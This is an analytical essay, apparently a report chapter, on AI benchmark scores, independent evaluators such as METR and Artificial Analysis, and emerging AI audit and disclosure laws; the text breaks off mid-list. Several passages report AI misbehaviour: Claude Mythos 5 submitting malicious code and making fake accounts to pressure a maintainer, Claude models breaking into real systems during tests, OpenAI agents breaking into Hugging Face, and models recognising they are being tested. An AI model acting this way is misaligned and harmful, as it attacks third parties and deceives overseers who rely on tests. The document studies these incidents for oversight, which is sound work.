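In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) previewed a test in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot. The model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. It then keeps only the notes and code it wrote during practice, and Artificial Analysis scores it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. A model that had only memorised where things stood would do badly in these scenes. Every model gets the same number of practice runs, and no developer chose that number to suit its own product, though five is arbitrary and the ranking might differ with ten.

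The tester has to pay for this use of the models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its tests cost $0.21 per task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. At those prices, running 1,000 tasks three times would cost $630 with Luna and $8,250 with Fable 5, not including pay for the people who write the tasks and check the answers. Some tests, such as ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra, cost far more.

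Publishing the cost beside the score helps buyers the way Gray's price per transaction did. In the July comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable 5's score at $1.04 per task, a little over a third of Fable 5's cost.

The founders of Artificial Analysis told the podcast *Latent Space* in January 2026 that the company sells research subscriptions to companies and private benchmarking to AI developers, but nobody pays for a place on its public list. Some of the companies it ranks are therefore also its customers, which is a milder form of the conflict of interest at credit-rating agencies. The founders also said that they open accounts a vendor can't trace to them, so that the vendor can't give testers a better model than customers get. Consumer Reports sends out secret shoppers for the same reason.

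Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded mainly by grants and commissioned work, including FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. University projects also depend on grants and tend to be slower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI agents still failed roughly one attempt in three, but developers have since replaced most of the models on which that figure was based.

Outside scores often match the developers' own, as Epoch found for GPQA. When they differ, as they did for o3 on FrontierMath, the two sides have often tested different things. A more recent example is Meta's claim, reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026), that Muse Spark 1.1 surpassed prior products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*, Artificial Analysis gave the model 51 on its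 Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. It scored 71.3 on coding, behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 76.5 and had been on sale for a month. Meta's claim may still be true of some older products, but buyers were choosing among current ones.

In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as its most capable models, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to work through a job. In November Artificial Analysis reported that Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It also reported that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

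The score of 44 doesn't disprove Meta's claim, because the index combines many kinds of work and a model can lead on some agent tasks but still get a mediocre total. Artificial Analysis also had not tested the Full version. Still, the score gives buyers a reason to ask which version and which tasks Meta's claim refers to.

Scores from different months are also hard to compare. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 51 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 54. A month later, its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) listed the same two models at 53 and 57, presumably because the company had changed the index or rerun the tests. Muse Spark 1.3 itself scored 61, well above the 44 that Muse Wonder got in November. Either the index had become much harder by then, or Muse Wonder did worse on it than Meta's older model.

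Even these testers can come to depend on developers. Artificial Analysis disclosed that Meta gave it access to Muse Spark 1.2 before release. Readers want scores on launch day, so a tester that loses early access by annoying a developer may also lose some of its audience. Artificial Analysis did, however, report separate scores for Muse Spark 1.3, giving 61 to the version customers could use and 62 to a stronger setting available only to some of Meta's partners.

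### The dispute over voting questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting. NPR reported that 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

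Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a chatbot often comes with instructions, web search and filters that API users may have to add themselves.

Testers had run into the same problem two years earlier. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects gathered about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others to judge how five AI models answered voters' questions. They rated half of the answers inaccurate. PBS reported that four of the five models gave the wrong answer that voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before election day, although the state allows same-day registration. The organisers had used the developer interfaces, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that chatbots on the web don't always give the same answers. Meta called the findings "meaningless" for that reason.

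That was too harsh, because other companies build their own products on the developer interface, and voters may use those products too. AI Democracy Projects (2024) worried about the combined effect of hundreds of small mistakes, which could come from any of these products. But a tester who wants the error rate of the chatbot on Meta's or Anthropic's own website has to test it there, not through the developer interface.

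The nonprofit's second test was therefore the right response in 2026, but the strength of its evidence depends on the number of questions. If each version of Claude answered 100 questions and got a third of them wrong, each error rate would have a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 6.7. The test might easily miss a difference of as much as 13 points in the web version's favor. A difference that large would matter to voters, but Claude would still be wrong about 20% of the time, twice as often as ChatGPT.

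Tests of the website are incomplete because two people can get different answers from the same chatbot. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project studying these differences. The researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the chatbots' accuracy or bias.

### What each level of access allows

Without special access, anyone can check whether a chatbot knows the voting rules, but when an evaluator tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, the answer depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see.

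| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The product that customers buy | How often the product succeeds or fails | What the model could do without safeguards |
| No safeguards | The model with its filters switched off | What a criminal could do if the safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes as it works through a problem | Whether the model wrote about cheating or being in a test | Anything the model worked out without writing it down |
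| Weights | A copy of the model on the evaluator's own computers | How the model behaves after extra training, or when someone alters its internal calculations | How the developer uses and monitors the model |
| Staff and internal documents | Interviews, logs and unpublished results | Whether the developer's public account matches its records | Anything the developer didn't record or hand over |

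According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 without its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario, and telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

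The replay ruled out the most reassuring explanation, that the model thought it was in an exercise. A tester using the public product might not have learned this, because the safeguards could have blocked the attack first. For the same reason, the test is weak evidence about what ordinary customers would see.

Reasoning traces can show that a test isn't working. Apollo got early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before its release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no glaring misbehaviour, but the model wrote so often about being in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. If Apollo had seen only the final answers, it might have reported a clean result.

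Developers that sell access to a model rarely give outsiders its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI, which is part of NIST, was able to run the models on its own servers when it evaluated them in 2025. DeepSeek therefore couldn't watch the test, change the models partway through or close CAISI's account.

A developer that prepares records for an outsider may find its own mistakes. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was collecting transcripts for METR in August when it noticed some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

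All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it was not. Testing a powerful model without safeguards can itself cause harm, so developers have a fair reason to limit who does it.

Evaluators of frontier models usually have only weeks, whereas a TPC member gets 60 days for the much simpler job of checking a competitor's database result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered one month at four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies might start operating without their developers' permission. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR (2026) also sorted incidents by how far an agent had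 knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how deceptive it had been. In a separate project, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low".

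Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm. It also argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

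Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

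The reason for METR's verdict affects how long the verdict is likely to hold. Good safeguards might keep working for a while as models improve, but developers are working as fast as they can to remove the protection that comes from limited ability. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence about the models of July 2026 but much weaker evidence about their successors.

The doubt about methods matters even more. Suppose a reader starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the assessment would return "low" 95% of the time if the risk really were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. After a "low" verdict, the chance of a high risk is

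0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

The reader has learned little. If the assessment missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same verdict would cut the chance of a high risk to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, and METR's complaint is roughly that nobody knows the real ones.

Jurkovic and his co-authors worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review can't judge for themselves how bad the omitted examples are.

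Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for this, since the review is unflattering. But we can't tell from one case whether Anthropic would have used either right against a harsher review.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. "Affirms" seems a little strong for a best guess.

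METR had reached similar verdicts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) was concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. It relied partly on its own later tests. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey small enough for one answer to matter.

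METR may have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, or because the risk was low each time. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show which explanation is right, since even a disaster with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen. METR's detailed criticisms are better evidence of its independence than its verdicts are, because it found real errors and published them.

### Who pays, who selects, who designs and who publishes

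| Evaluator | Who pays | Who selects | Who designs the tests | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Its subscribers and clients, including AI developers | Artificial Analysis, among the models it can reach | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| METR, October review | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic, which chose the evidence in its report | Mostly Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto |
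| METR, team inside Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | METR, within the access Anthropic gives it | METR | METR, subject to redactions |
| UK AISI | The British government | AISI, among the models developers provide | AISI | AISI, within its agreements with developers |

METR has long refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Money is therefore less of a threat to its independence than it was to that of the credit-rating agencies. Its dependence on access is a bigger threat, because METR can't do this work without access to the models, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

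Anthropic changed the terms on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, following a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive information.

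METR's first reports with such extensive access came out on 5 November, heavily redacted. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is far better than undisclosed redactions, although nobody outside can check the reasoning.

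In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In August the company announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

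In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have government backing.

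The point about authority is right unless a law requires companies to let evaluators in. The point about staff is also strong, because six people can't read 481 million transcripts. They would have to rely on automated searches, and Anthropic used Claude for part of its own search. Social ties worry outsiders because sympathy can easily affect a judgment about whether a risk is "low". But METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that friendship keeps it quiet.

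Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. METR seems to meet this standard. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, is a more doubtful case because it has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies.

Evaluators need good tests as well as independence and access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. METR's best-known measurement estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half of the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in the larger collection behind it have public solutions, as METR acknowledges, so there is a risk that models saw the solutions in training. METR and Epoch's newer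 MirrorCode benchmark makes copying harder by requiring models to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

Evaluators also lack an agreed standard to check against, whereas a TPC auditor has a rulebook that defines a valid result. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that many researchers can argue about it and work out better methods. Anthropic's redactions in November withheld much of that evidence from everyone except METR.

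## Disclosure and audit rules for AI developers

Anthropic voluntarily let METR inspect its models and records, and decided what METR had to redact. Governments have begun to make some kinds of disclosure compulsory. Their rules can require developers to publish results, to give an outside tester access, or to have a claim certified, three duties that people often confuse.

If Halden had to publish results, it would post its own test of 200 emails. If it had to admit an outside tester, it would let someone else run different emails through the software. If it needed certification for its 90% claim, a qualified outsider would check the figure against agreed rules. A company can meet any one of these duties without meeting the others. A TPC sponsor has to publish a full disclosure report and pass an audit, but it doesn't have to lend its machine to a rival.

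### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, wherever the companies are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

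These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement started on schedule on 2 August 2026, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The postponements that companies won apply to other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

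The Act is vague about how to test a model. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the details. A developer can follow the Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

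The law firm BCLP explains that before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and the measures against them. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public gets a summary of the report at most, whereas anyone can download a TPC full disclosure report.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can skip this evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a model that looks no more capable than an older one may not need an outside evaluator. This gives a developer that runs those benchmarks itself a new reason to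 want a low score.

The Code also contains something close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release (Samwald et al.). They may not take legal action against these evaluators or cut off their access for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. But the company decides which applicants to accept, and those it rejects get none of this protection.

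The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a far more serious threat than the TPC's fines.

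The Office may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office also depends on hearing about problems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports his complaint and the Office's new channels for whistleblowers and the public.

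On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their testing and safety duties. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then.

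### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model that covers matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions.

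Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can comply by saying so, because SB 53 does not require developers to give outside evaluators access. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a system card can serve as the transparency report.

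Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public can't see these summaries. According to the policy-tracking service PolicyRisk, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

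An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. The California Legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours.

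New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, so large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, but they won't need an auditor. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

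New York's Department of Financial Services will also have broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, which are used to outside inspection. Its new power could be important because it could tighten the reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

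Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits don't start until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York.

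The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. If the framework requires a test for hacking ability before each release, the auditor can confirm that the company ran one. But a poor test harness may have made the model look harmless, and an audit of compliance alone might not reveal this.

### The FRONTIER Act

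The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds a second kind of check to address this weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and then sorts developers by size.

A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of compliance with its framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

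A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the developer's other protections were good enough. The verifier could ask for access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad finding from the government. Anthropic, by contrast, could have stopped METR from publishing its October review.

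Each verifier would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use. It would lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had found the problem, recommended a suitable remedy and been ignored. This rule would give the verifier a stronger reason to be strict than a TPC auditor has.

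It is much less clear what a verifier would certify. Under the bill, protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would probably speed up cancer research but had a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the risk, and about whether the chance was really one in 1,000.

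Supporters see the flexibility as an advantage. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that Congress should license verifiers because detailed technical standards in a law would not keep up with AI. He has a good point, since SWE-bench Verified went from standard to obsolete in less than two years. But the Under Secretary would have to judge each verifier's methods, so the system would depend heavily on that official's expertise and independence.

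The bill also has useful rules on what developers publish. They could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in a transparency report, or "convey a false impression", about anything the report must cover. They would have to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full text. But the draft is inconsistent, because a separate clause gives the government only a redacted copy of the compliance audit. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, or up to $30 million for a report that was 30 days late.

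The FRONTIER Act was still pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act immediately, developers would have at least a year before their first audit.

### Anthropic's draft bill

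On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and that they could accept fees from developers, provided the fees did not depend on the result.

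Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The history of bond ratings supports his prediction, and even an evaluator paid a fixed fee can want repeat business. Licensing would not remove that temptation, but an evaluator that gave in to it would risk losing its licence.

The two bills have similar thresholds for blocking a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, but its list of causes is somewhat longer and includes chemical and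 nuclear weapons.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

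Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have the same 72 hours to warn the Commerce Department, but the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

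This criticism is strong because a court case can take a long time, and a model that stays in use until a judge rules may do damage that suspending it during an appeal would have largely prevented. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending them on grounds of catastrophic risk.

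One reasonable argument for involving a court first is that an administration could use emergency orders to punish a company it disliked. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But the FRONTIER Act already has time limits, hearings and judicial review to guard against this. A court could also review an order within days of its issue, which would protect companies without making the government wait.

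Both bills would override the new state laws on frontier AI, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) said that a federal law that replaces state rules should at least be able to change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. However, Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

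Anthropic defended the bill as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. These replies did not settle whether evaluators would need a licence.

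| Rule | Duty to publish | Duty to admit an outside tester | Duty to have a claim certified | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | A summary of training data, while the main risk report goes to the AI Office | Yes for Code signatories, with exemptions, and the AI Office can test any covered model | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | No | No | Yes |
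| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | No | No | No, starts January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Much as in California | An auditor, who need not test the model | Compliance with the company's own framework | No, starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, transparency reports and redacted audits | A licensed verifier, for very large developers | Compliance, and for very large developers the adequacy of their protections | No, still a bill |

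None of these rules gives ordinary customers a right to benchmark a model and publish the score, so none would release a customer from Cognition's publication ban.

### Voluntary standards for evaluators

Laws that require an "independent audit" do not specify how much the auditor should see. AVERI, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, tried to address this in January 2026 with a proposal for "frontier AI auditing". The proposal would assign each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence the audit justifies.

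At level 1, an outsider examines a particular system for a limited time and relies partly on the company's word. AVERI considers the best current practice to be roughly at this level. At level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions. The higher levels move towards continuous checking, and level 4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. AVERI proposed level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and recognised that the top levels would need methods that did not yet exist.

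By this scale, METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was probably level 1, since METR worked from a document that Anthropic had written. The METR team inside Anthropic's offices is closer to level 2. These placements are rough, but they show why a scale would help. A company could truthfully call either arrangement an "independent review", and readers couldn't quickly tell how different the two were.

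The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and the research nonprofit Transluce, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It covers evaluators' access, their independence, and what they tell readers about both. The evaluators wrote the standard for their own work, so it binds a developer only if the developer accepts the conditions in its agreement with the evaluator. A developer that dislikes them can look for a less demanding evaluator.

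A shared standard could still give evaluators more bargaining power. A developer could hire somebody else if METR alone insisted on the right to publish, but if every respected evaluator did, the developer would have to agree or go without a credible evaluation. The TPC's members made a similar agreement when they all accepted audits, but they were the vendors themselves and could bind one another.

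### Advertising and securities law

The new AI laws mostly concern catastrophic risks, so older laws are more likely to apply to a developer that exaggerates its model's programming skill. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising of any product. Under its 1984 policy on advertising claims, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to test results, the company must have at least the evidence it claims to have.

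The FTC applied this to an AI accuracy claim in April 2025. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado had promoted the tool for many kinds of writing, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic text. Halden made the same mistake when it used a test for one shoe shop to support a claim about "customer requests".

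Workado agreed to an order that forbids it from making claims about its products' effectiveness without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers and send compliance reports to the FTC. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so other sellers may conclude that an exaggerated score is worth the risk. The case depended on independent test results, which a publication ban can keep from the public.

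Competitors can sue too, under the federal Lanham Act. When an advertisement claims that tests prove a product is better, a rival can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without having to show that the product is worse. An AI developer that ran its own model in a special harness and its rival's in a standard one could be vulnerable to such a suit if it hid the difference. But courts allow vague boasts, known as puffery. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" might count as puffery, but a false score in the table below it would not.

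A developer that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933. Investors can sue if the statement is materially false or omits something needed to keep it from being misleading, and they generally don't have to prove that the company knew. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. A bank therefore has a reason to ask how the company measured a benchmark score before allowing it in the statement, which is a kind of audit that no AI law requires.

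Investors have a harder case over a score that appears only in a release post, because they normally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that the false statement mattered to the share price.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already acted over claims about what an AI product could do. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its AI eliminated the need for human order-taking, although people had to help with the great majority of orders. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

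Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a restaurant that bought Presto's system because of the same claim would have to rely on its contract or on laws against deceptive selling.

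## Which conditions for trust carry over to frontier models

Database vendors and carmakers had many reasons to exaggerate, yet buyers learned to rely on some of their figures because outsiders audited the tests, read the full details or ran their own tests. AI developers' scores are unreliable in similar ways. A developer may, for instance, publish the best of several tries or the score of a version that nobody can buy. Remedies that corrected these faults in other industries could therefore work for AI too.

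This argument only works under six conditions:

1. The system tested is the system sold.
2. The specification settles what counts as a valid run.
3. The product does not behave differently under test.
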